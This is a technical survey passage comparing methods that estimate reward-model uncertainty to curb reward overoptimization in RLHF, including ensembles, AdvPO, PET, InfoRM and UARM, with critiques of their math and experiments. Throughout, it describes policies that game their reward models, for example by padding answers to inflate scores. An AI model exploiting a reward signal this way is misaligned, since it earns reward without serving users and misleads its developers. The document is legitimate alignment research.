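### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty under the same conditions. Three of them use 20 output heads on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, and a Bayesian last layer, respectively. The fourth, *Monte Carlo dropout*, switches off random parts of a network's final features 20 times and measures how much the reward changes. For this method, the reward comes from a policy trained directly on preference comparisons. It is proportional to the log of the ratio of that policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's.

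To deal with offsets, the team trains the heads and adapters with a penalty that pulls every member's scores toward zero. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked. A second penalty keeps each head close to its random starting weights so the heads don't become too similar.

The researchers started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained on three datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

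Their main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident about 400 of these, as well as about 20 of its 200 mistakes. Its score is

$$\frac{400}{800 + 0.2\cdot 200} - \frac{20}{200 + 0.2\cdot 800} \approx 0.42$$

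The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the 20 heads on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Heads and Bayesian layers did much better with a Skywork model, whose features already suited the task, than with a general Qwen3 model. With Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the language model. Increasing model size improved the score less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

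All the methods were reasonably calibrated by the usual measure, *expected calibration error*, which was typically below 0.10. This measure groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct predictions in each group. The corresponding error for the bounds on the preference probability was typically below 0.04, but this is an easier test because it counts only violations of the bounds. A method that always gave the uninformative bounds of 0 and 1 would have no error.

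These measures also don't show that a standard deviation has the right size. *RewardUQ* omits the weights wᵢ from the Bayesian formula so that updates take little compute. Since the correct weights are at most 1/4, this at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data dominate the prior. *RewardUQ* then sets the interval at plus or minus half the reduced value. A developer can still use such intervals to rank responses by uncertainty, but not as posterior standard deviations in a formula like λ = 1/(2β).

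The responses in RewardBench are fixed, and none came from a policy optimized against the tested models. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so its results don't show which uncertainty estimate would hold up best when policy training exploits a reward model's errors. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, and that using this uncertainty to decide which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random.

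### Five reward models against one policy

Coste and colleagues say their experiment was the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in RLHF for language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, using open models and data. The policy has 1.4 billion parameters. The gold reward model has 7 billion, and the developers of the AlpacaFarm dataset had trained it on human preferences. The policy generated two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one.

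The researchers made 25% of the labels wrong in half of the experiments, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. The other experiments used clean labels. The researchers then trained five proxy models on the full dataset. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion.

The policy optimized one of four scores: a single proxy's score, the mean of all five, the lowest of the five, or the mean minus λ times the variance. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers generated up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 processors.

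All three ensemble scores improved on the average result for a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, while the mean overoptimized with noisy labels. The clean-label runs are a weak test of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, though, because Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce without label noise, even with single proxies.

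The percentages also depend on where the gold score's zero point is. An increase from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were 1 higher, the same improvement would be a 21% gain.

Single proxies varied a lot. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did, so a developer could not have picked the safe proxy by validation loss. Some of the ensemble's advantage may be protection against an unlucky seed.

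Under PPO, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. The gold reward still didn't decline when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, or when 35% of the labels were wrong. Coste and colleagues take the longer run as a sign that performance will stay near its best however far the optimization goes. But with a KL penalty, the training objective has a fixed optimum, so more steps don't keep moving the policy further from the initial one.

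The researchers also tracked disagreement during PPO. Disagreement started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, even though all five proxies learned from the same labels. Noise makes each comparison less informative, so the seed has more influence on the result. The variance then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore keeps the policy among responses on which the proxies agree. Coste and colleagues don't report whether the responses with the most disagreement were the ones the proxies overrated most.

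In the appendices and robustness checks, most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. Four proxies did noticeably better than three, but adding a fifth helped little. A variance estimated from five scores is very imprecise, so the early plateau suggests that precision matters little here, perhaps because training averages over many responses.

### Averaging and the penalty

An ensemble can help in two ways. Its mean is more accurate than a single score, and its spread allows a penalty. Coste and colleagues' win rates help to separate these effects. For each prompt, they checked whether the policy's answer had a higher gold score than the answer of a policy trained on a single proxy, and averaged the results over the five proxies. A method with no advantage would win about 50% of the time. With 25% label noise, the results were:

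| Procedure | Proxy size | Mean of five | Mean minus 0.5 times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain comes from averaging. With the largest proxies, the mean alone adds 22 points to the 50% baseline, and the penalty adds 1.5 more. In PPO, the penalty contributes more than averaging. With the smallest proxies, the mean is hardly better than a single model, while the penalty adds 8 points.

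One explanation is that PPO moves the policy into regions where a single proxy is badly wrong. A large error in one proxy raises the mean but lowers the penalized score, so only the mean keeps rewarding such responses. The KL coefficients fit this explanation. In the main PPO comparison with noisy labels, the mean worked best with a coefficient of 0.1, whereas the penalized score needed only 0.01.

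Win rates don't show how bad the worst answers are. In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean and the penalized score win almost equally often, although the average gold score declined only for the mean. A few very bad answers could explain both results. The standard deviations are about 1 point for best-of-n and 3 to 4 points for PPO, but they reflect differences among the five opponents, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with another ensemble using new seeds.

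The sample answers help check what the gold score measures. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a shorter answer with less padding, but it wrongly placed Seattle-Tacoma International Airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is roughly 14 miles south.

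### Adapters trained to differ

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to get a useful spread of reward estimates from five LoRA adapters. They start from a weakness of the KL penalty, which is never negative on average but can be negative for a single response. Suppose the policy has reduced the probability of a bad answer from 1% to 0.1%. The log ratio is then −2.3, so the answer gets a bonus of 2.3β if the policy samples it. If the reward model also overrates the answer, the KL penalty does nothing to discourage it at that point.

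The objective subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward. The penalty uses the deviation relative to its average over earlier responses, so a response with less disagreement than usual gets a small bonus.

Ordinary LoRA adapters were too similar. During training, their disagreement rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, and after that it barely distinguished good answers from those of an overoptimized policy. Zhai and colleagues made the adapters differ by stacking their A matrices vertically and rewarding a large *nuclear norm*, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, relative to that matrix's overall size. If five adapters each had a single row of length 1, this ratio would be 1 for identical rows and √5, about 2.2, for perpendicular ones. Disagreement among the adapters trained this way rose gradually as the policy moved away from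 its starting point.

However, different parameters don't guarantee different scores, and Zhai and colleagues' training loss makes the spread hard to interpret. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the average of the five scores rather than to each member's score. If one member prefers an answer by 10 points and another prefers the alternative by 8, the loss is the same as if both preferred the first answer by 1. A member therefore doesn't have to be a plausible reward model on its own, and the spread can include differences that cancel out in the average.

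The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons, with five members in each ensemble:

| Reward model | Summaries, about 350 million parameters | Helpful dialogue, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, all parameters trained | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| LoRA ensemble trained to differ | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The adapters required training only 4.53% of the smaller model's parameters and 1.25% of the larger one's. Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors between 0.48 and 0.52, with slightly lower values for the ensembles. These can hardly be ordinary calibration errors, since a model that is right 69% of the time and whose confidence is always 99% has an error of only 0.30. The published definition groups comparisons by how much higher the preferred answer scored, so nearly every group is either all correct or all incorrect, and even a perfectly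 calibrated model would get a large error.

In the summarization experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy optimized the ensemble's score, and a 6-billion-parameter model supplied both the training labels and the gold score. The policy overoptimized substantially when it maximized the mean, and the standard-deviation penalty eliminated the decline in gold score in runs with four seeds. This comparison changes only the penalty, so it supports the conclusion from Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. It is weaker evidence about averaging, because Zhai and colleagues trained the five adapters jointly, as parts of one average, whereas Coste and colleagues averaged independently trained models.

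The penalized method also reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF in the dialogue experiment, where both the policy and the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but the two methods differed in their reward model as well as in the penalty. The gold model had only 3 billion parameters, though it was trained on more preference data than the proxy. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too conservative about good answers that differ only slightly from familiar ones.

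### Later tests

Fu and Xue repeated the three ensemble objectives in 2026 as baselines for their own method, a single reward model that merges several expert networks. They used four proxies with 1.1 billion parameters, trained them on human preferences instead of gold labels, and ran PPO with the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues recommend. A language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged the final answers. The table shows how often two versions of Fu and Xue's method won and lost against each ensemble, with ties making up the rest:

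| Opponent | Six-expert version: wins / losses | Four-expert version: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of four | 22.0% / 17.6% | 11.8% / 17.1% |
| Lowest of four | 28.3% / 11.5% | 27.0% / 9.6% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 23.9% / 13.7% | 16.5% / 9.6% |

The plain mean was the strongest opponent in both columns and the only one to beat either version, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found with PPO. The evidence is indirect, because the three ensembles never competed with one another, and most comparisons ended in ties. The single reward models were also suspiciously weak: on a separate helpfulness dataset, one matched human choices only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Still, the penalty's advantage over the mean evidently doesn't carry over to every setup.

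The gain was also modest in Sun and colleagues' test with larger, 8-billion-parameter reward models, where using the lowest of five scores raised the policy's peak win rate by about one percentage point. None of these ensemble experiments included human evaluation of the trained policies.

### What a gold reward model leaves open

Coste and colleagues define the gold score as the true reward, so the measured improvements are real within their experiment. Whether people would also see them depends on what the gold model and the proxies have in common. Both are language models that learned a single score from comparisons. Suppose padding adds 2 points to the gold score but has no value to people. The gold model then labels padded answers as better, and the proxies learn to reward padding. This counts as correct in the experiment, so a policy that pads its answers would appear to improve.

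Coste and colleagues added artificial noise by making labels wrong at a fixed rate, which is simpler than human disagreement. People disagree more about some pairs than others and may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Averaging and more data can reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of a shared bias.

Fu and Xue's gold model has 13 billion parameters, but it is even closer to its proxies because they trained it on the same preference data. A misleading pattern in that data can therefore affect both the proxies and the gold model, so the separate judgments by GPT-4.1 nano are more informative than the gold scores, although a language model may also favor superficial features.

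A stronger judge with independent errors creates the opposite problem. Afrin and Shihab show that if a judge's scores contain independent noise with variance τ², measuring the members' errors against those scores adds τ² to each member's error variance and to the covariance between every pair. Disagreement among the members stays the same, so the judge's noise can't be distinguished from an error that all members share.

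Afrin and Shihab propose measuring each member's error against two judges and taking the covariance between the two sets of results. Noise from either judge then drops out, provided the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. Two similar language models would probably not satisfy this condition, so they suggest pairing a language model with an exact check, such as a program that verifies the answer to a mathematics problem.

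## Letting reward uncertainty limit how far training moves a language model

A variance penalty lowers the reward of a response when that reward is uncertain. Developers can instead keep the reward unchanged and limit how much the policy changes where the reward is uncertain. The ordinary KL penalty doesn't account for reward uncertainty, because it depends only on the probabilities under the trained and reference policies. Raising a response's probability from 1% to 10% incurs the same penalty whether its score is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none.

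### A KL constraint weighted by variance

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, charge more for changes to uncertain responses. They trained ten reward models as output heads on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using about 50,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. The heads had the same data and settings, yet they gave very different scores to the same short answer about who created Superman. (Some of that spread may be the arbitrary offset of Bradley-Terry scores.) The variance of the ten scores, σ², then weights the KL term:

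$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\sigma^2(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and ε is the budget for change.

Their main theorem covers a simpler version, which limits the sum of σ²(π − π₀)² over all responses. The theorem implies that, compared with an unweighted limit on the sum of (π − π₀)², this limit does not increase the chance that the resulting policy does worse than the starting policy. It assumes that each score equals the true reward plus a normal error with mean zero and known variance, and that the errors of different responses are independent.

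A case with two responses per prompt shows why the weighting helps. Let gᵢ be the true reward gap between the responses to prompt i, and ĝᵢ its estimate, with error variance sᵢ². Under the unweighted limit, the policy shifts probability in proportion to ĝᵢ. Under the weighted limit, it shifts in proportion to ĝᵢ/sᵢ². If the steps are small enough to keep all probabilities positive, the chances of a loss are

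$$P_{\text{unweighted}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sum g_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum g_i^2 s_i^2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{weighted}} = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\sum g_i^2/s_i^2}\right)$$

and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality guarantees that the second is never larger. Suppose there are two prompts with true gaps of 1, one estimated with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 5. The unweighted policy ends up worse than the starting policy 35% of the time and the weighted policy 15% of the time. The size of the budget has no effect on these numbers, because a longer step in the same direction makes a gain or a loss larger without changing its sign.

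Another, less useful theorem in the paper penalizes the policy's estimated gain by subtracting β standard deviations. The claim is that the best penalized gain is probably a lower bound on the best true gain. The stated probability falls as β rises, but a larger penalty can't make a lower bound less likely to hold, so the exponent in the formula must be inverted. The proof also requires β to exceed the length of the vector of standardized errors, which is about 32 for 1,000 responses and too large a penalty to use in training.

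### Smaller steps and safer directions

Banerjee and Gopalan tested the idea in a simulation with 1,000 responses. They fixed the true rewards, drew many sets of noisy estimates and computed a policy from each. With error variances between 3 and 100, the true returns had a standard deviation of 0.04 for the weighted policies and 0.13 for the unweighted ones, with means of 4.644 and 4.643. With variances between 70 and 100, the weights hardly differed, and the standard deviations were 0.12 for the weighted policies and 0.14 for the unweighted ones.

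Much of the reduction may come from shorter steps. To make the comparison fair, Banerjee and Gopalan multiplied the weighted budget by the smallest variance so that the weighted policy never moves farther than the unweighted one, but it usually moves much less. If the variances range evenly from 3 to 100, and the errors are much larger than the differences in true reward, the weighted step is about a third as long as the unweighted one. Shortening the unweighted step to a third would also have reduced the standard deviation from 0.13 to about 0.04. A comparison at equal step length would show how much the weighting itself contributes.

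The language-model experiment trained many copies of GPT-2 with PPO, with and without the weighting. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the results, and there was no human evaluation. The average score was 0.22 with the weighting and 0.34 without it in a run of 40 policies, and 0.41 and 0.43 in a run of 100. By a normal approximation, the weighted policies were more likely than the unweighted ones to score below the starting policy in the first run, contrary to the theorem, and less likely in the second. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to either run, because the training reward multiplies the log ratio by σ instead of σ² and the heads' errors are unlikely to be independent.

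### The optimum depends on a missing term

For the KL version, Banerjee and Gopalan give the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

where R̂ is the estimated reward. This can't be right in general, because the policy would depend on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Suppose the long necklace answer has a score of 2 and a variance of 4, the short one has a score of 1 and a variance of 1, and the starting policy gives each half the time. With β = 1, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so the formula favors the short answer by 1.6 to 1. Subtracting 2 from both scores changes the exponents to 0 and −1, and the formula now favors the long answer by 2.7 to 1.

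The error comes from the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier ν enforces it for each prompt, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat R - \beta\sigma^2\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+1\right) - \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R-\nu}{\beta\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

If σ² is the same for every response, ν scales all the probabilities equally, so it cancels when they are normalized. If σ² varies, ν has to stay in the formula, and adding a constant to the scores shifts ν along with them. In the example, the correct policy gives the short answer 67% of the time with either set of scores.

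As a side effect, the weighted KL term also favors more certain responses. An ordinary KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when the policy hasn't moved. With unequal weights, the term can be negative, and its minimum is at a policy that has moved toward the more certain responses. If the two necklace answers had equal scores, the optimal policy would give the short one 74% of the time, however large β is. The quadratic version in the theorem doesn't have this side effect, and neither does a KL version that adds σ²(π₀ − π) for each response.

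### One worst case for the whole policy

A reward model's independent errors partly cancel when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. But a reward model that overrates padding does so on every padded answer, so its errors don't cancel if the policy pads all its answers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvPO, a method that accounts for such shared errors.

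AdvPO works with the last layer of a single reward model, where the score is φ̂ᵀe. Here e is the feature vector for a prompt and response, and φ̂ holds the learned weights. The uncertainty of one score is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum e\,e^\top$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, c is a small constant and b sets the level of caution. The formula resembles the one for a Bayesian last layer and adds little computation. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an error term that doesn't depend on the response, which AdvPO ignores.

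Because M adds up single responses instead of the differences between compared responses, it can overstate how much information the comparisons provide. For example, if every comparison pairs two answers in the same language, M can still include many French responses. The weight on the French feature then looks well known, even though the comparisons provide no information about it.

The objective considers every set of weights φ within a distance b of φ̂, with M defining the distance, and maximizes the policy's reward under the worst of them. To keep the objective from becoming too cautious, it measures reward relative to a set of acceptable reference answers. Let g be the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of the reference answers. The worst case has an exact solution:

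$$\min_{\phi}\;\phi^\top g \;=\; \hat\phi^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

This penalizes the standard deviation of the policy's average lead over the reference answers. Penalizing each sample separately would instead average the standard deviations of the individual responses, which is never smaller than the standard deviation of the average.

For example, suppose that all of the policy's answers are one unit longer than the reference answers, and that half are one unit more formal and half one unit less formal. With M equal to the identity matrix and b = 1, each answer differs from the reference by √2, so a per-sample penalty would subtract 1.41. AdvPO subtracts only 1, because the differences in formality cancel in the average, leaving only the extra length. Its penalty therefore depends only on length. A more formal answer of the same length as the reference loses nothing, and an answer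 one unit shorter than the reference gains 1.

This means AdvPO penalizes responses that are uncertain in unrelated ways less than Coste and colleagues' variance penalty does. It still penalizes a policy that drifts as a whole in one poorly tested direction, which is typical of reward hacking. But because opposite errors on different prompts cancel, AdvPO also allows policies in which those errors are large. The average error may be small even though some users get very bad answers.

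### Evidence for AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether U is high where the reward is wrong. They trained a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and used it to label the data for a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Every 10 steps of PPO, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and U for the policy's answers. They did this on a set of dialogues from Anthropic and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. U rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both datasets. On TL;DR, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap, even when the number of models was increased to five.

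This test uses the answers a policy produces while exploiting the proxy, so it is more relevant than checking calibration on fixed data. However, both U and the reward gap tend to grow as training moves the policy away from its starting point, so a plain measure of that distance, such as the KL divergence, might have tracked the gap just as well.

In the same setup, ordinary PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. They found that GPT-4's verdicts depended on the order of the answers, so they combined GPT-4 with human labeling. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

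| Opponent | Dialogue: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
| U as a penalty per sample | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67.0% / 30.0% |
| Ensemble of three, penalty per sample | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77.0% / 20.0% |
| Five LoRA adapters, penalty per sample | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84.0% / 16.0% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74.0% / 17.0% |

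AdvPO won every comparison, but on TL;DR the reference answers evidently contributed a lot. AdvPO led PPO by 57 points there, but by only 16 when PPO also used reference answers. Subtracting a reference score doesn't change which policy is best under PPO, because the policy can't affect that score, so it must have helped PPO by making training steadier. AdvPO also needed the reference answers to beat its own simpler version by a similar margin.

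The comparison with U as a per-sample penalty comes closest to isolating the effect of the joint worst case, since both methods use the same uncertainty. But the penalty method had no reference answers, so the 37-point lead on TL;DR combines the effects of the joint worst case and the reference answers. The policy trained with U as an ordinary penalty also beat PPO, by 33.5% to 27.0% on dialogue and by 50.0% to 30.0% on TL;DR.

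### Training the reward model to expect exploitation

AdvPO needs an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without one. They train the reward model to give low scores to a policy that exploits it, as long as it still predicts the recorded preferences. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

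1. For each of a batch of prompts, draw n responses from the starting policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw one response to each prompt from a reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model to reduce the winner's lead over the reference response, while also minimizing β times the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data.

The highest-scoring of many responses is likely to have an inflated score. Lowering that score makes the reward model's predictions worse and raises the loss if the comparisons support the score, but barely changes the loss if the score is an extrapolation.

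A linear reward model makes the connection to variance exact. Near the best fit, the loss summed over the comparisons grows as ½(φ − φ̂)ᵀH(φ − φ̂), where H⁻¹ is approximately the posterior covariance of the weights. For a fixed policy with an average feature difference g from the reference, the adjusted weights reduce its lead by

$$\frac{g^\top H^{-1} g}{\beta}$$

This is the variance of the estimated lead divided by β. PET therefore acts like a mean-variance penalty on the whole policy, without computing a variance. In a neural network, PET can also change the features, which AdvPO keeps fixed.

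Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, provided the reward model can represent the true reward. The guarantee improves with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it is weak. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, its leading factor of (1 + e⁵)² is about 22,000. Even with 100,000 comparisons, the bound is larger than 10, the greatest possible difference in reward.

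The main experiment trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on TL;DR, with n = 64 and β = 10. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct judged the policy's summaries against human ones. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen with the pessimistic reward won 38.2% of the time at n = 16 and 36.8% at n = 128, compared with 28.4% and 34.2% for the ordinary reward. PET therefore improved the choice of summaries, but the ordinary reward's win rate was still rising at the largest n, so there was no overoptimization for PET to prevent.

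PPO was a harder test, because Xu and colleagues also ran it with no KL penalty:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to a very bad policy, while the pessimistic reward led to a good one at a divergence of 114. This is strong evidence that pessimism can replace the KL penalty, at least in this setup. It also shows that a large divergence alone doesn't make a policy bad. Combining pessimism with the KL penalty did worse than using either one alone.

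The evidence that PET produces better policies than a KL penalty is weaker. The two policies' win rates against human summaries are almost equal, at 40.8% and 40.2%, although the PET policy won 57.2% of direct comparisons with the KL-penalized one. The PET policy won 50.1% of comparisons with DPO (direct preference optimization), the best-known direct alignment method.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies to continue IMDB movie reviews positively, and scored the results with the same model that had labeled the preferences. In the first run, PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. But after a second run with another random seed, PET's average was 96.1, which implies that it scored about 93.9 in that run. DPO scored 95.0 both times, so it beat PET in the second run.

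### Distance in a reward model's latent space

The KL penalty discourages a policy from rewording an answer, even when the content stays the same and the reward model judges the answer reliably. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes changes in what the reward model extracts from the answer.

The reward model InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a latent vector z before scoring it. Training rewards z for carrying information about which response people preferred and penalizes other information about the text. The aim is to discard features such as length when they don't reflect real preferences. But if annotators in the data preferred longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training does not favor removing it.

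Miao and colleagues observed that reward-hacked responses lie far from the starting policy's responses in this latent space. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m)$$

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of the starting policy's responses. A deviation counts for more in a direction where those responses hardly vary. With variances of 4 and 0.25 in two directions, moving 2 units in the first gives D² = 1, while moving 2 units in the second gives D² = 16. During reinforcement learning, a penalty called IBL discourages responses with a large distance.

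The formula looks like AdvPO's eᵀM⁻¹e, but the matrix comes from the starting policy's answers instead of the preference data. A large distance therefore means that an answer is unusual for the starting policy, not necessarily that the preference data left its reward uncertain. Miao and colleagues prove that IBL is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the latent space, but this pessimism targets the right answers only to the extent that unusual latent vectors match errors in the reward. A new and much better kind of answer could also be far from the starting policy's answers.

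The researchers also use this distance to monitor training. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and the researchers flag any response with a p-value below a cutoff such as 0.01, which in two dimensions means a D² above 9.2. With that cutoff, the share of flagged responses should stay near 1% for a policy that behaves like the starting one, and a rising share is a reason to stop training.

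Miao and colleagues used four language models and 15 datasets to test whether hacked responses are outliers. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses and judged the final policies, with a tie counted as half a win. They report that InfoRM consistently beat a standard reward model and that IBL improved the results further. Because GPT-4 did both jobs, a flaw it overlooks would be missing from both results.

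### Reweighting the update itself

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) shrink a response's advantage in GRPO when its score is uncertain. Their method, UARM, uses a reward model that predicts quantiles of the rating a response would get, with the median as the reward.

To turn the quantiles into an interval, Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data. They use it to find how many neighboring quantile ranges the narrowest interval must span to contain 90% of the actual ratings, then apply that number to new responses. This procedure, a form of *conformal prediction*, guarantees that on average 90% of the intervals contain the actual rating, provided the new responses are of the same kind as the held-out data. A policy in training produces responses of a different kind, and they acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals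 unreliable.

The width of the interval gives a noise variance σᵢ² for each response. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate of the real differences in quality, σ_s². The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}$$

The first factor is the Bayesian shrinkage factor, with the group's spread as the prior variance. UARM therefore corrects for noise but isn't risk-averse. An uncertain response with a high score still gets a positive advantage. UARM also avoids the zero-point problem in Singha's discount, because it shrinks the distance from the group's average rather than the raw reward.

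For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but Pan and colleagues divide the width by 1.645, which makes their noise variance four times too large. As a result, if actual noise accounts for a quarter or more of the variance in a group's scores, the estimate of σ_s² drops to almost zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that group.

The other problem is that μ is still the plain average of the scores. Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8 and a bloated one scores 20, which raises the average to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the bloated answer an advantage of 1.66 and the concise one −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the bloated answer and 1 for each of the others, UARM reduces the bloated answer's advantage to about 0.40. But the concise answer is still below the average,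 and its advantage falls to about −0.22. An average that gave less weight to uncertain scores would be about 6, which would make the concise answer's advantage positive.

Pan and colleagues trained no policy, so their experiments don't show how these effects work in training. They measured how accurately the reward model predicts ratings on the half of the test data where its uncertainty is lowest. No person or language model judged any generated answers. In the abstract, they claim less reward hacking and better alignment, but they leave broader tests of online training to future work.

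UARM did better on that test than every other method compared. Its predictions explained 54.3% of the variation in helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives and 35.7% for an ordinary reward model on a randomly chosen half. On UltraFeedback the figures were 79.4%, 77.0% and 56.3%. So the intervals are good at identifying which responses in an existing dataset have ratings the model can predict.

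## Penalizing variance across several reward signals

UARM and the ensemble methods deal with uncertainty about a single reward. Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one each for correctness, safety and the required format. The variance across these rewards measures how unevenly a response scores, not how uncertain the scores are, so penalizing it favors responses that do fairly well on all of them.

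### How an average hides a failure

The simplest approach adds up the rewards and uses GRPO to standardize the total within each group of responses. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the resulting advantage correlates more strongly with rewards that vary more, so those rewards dominate. In a common test of tool calling, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1, so format has little influence on the total.

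Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardize each reward separately before combining them. For reward j and response g,

$$Z_j^{(g)} = \frac{R_j^{(g)}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of reward j within the group. The response's advantage is the average of its standardized rewards, up to a later rescaling. This keeps information that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one more reward than the other response or two more. Adding the separately standardized rewards gives 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second.

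Rescaling can also enlarge noise. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a related adjustment, which rescales every criterion to have the same average gap between responses that satisfy it and responses that don't. Even though they computed the adjustment from the correct labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. They attribute the drop partly to criteria with small gaps, where dividing by the gap magnifies errors.

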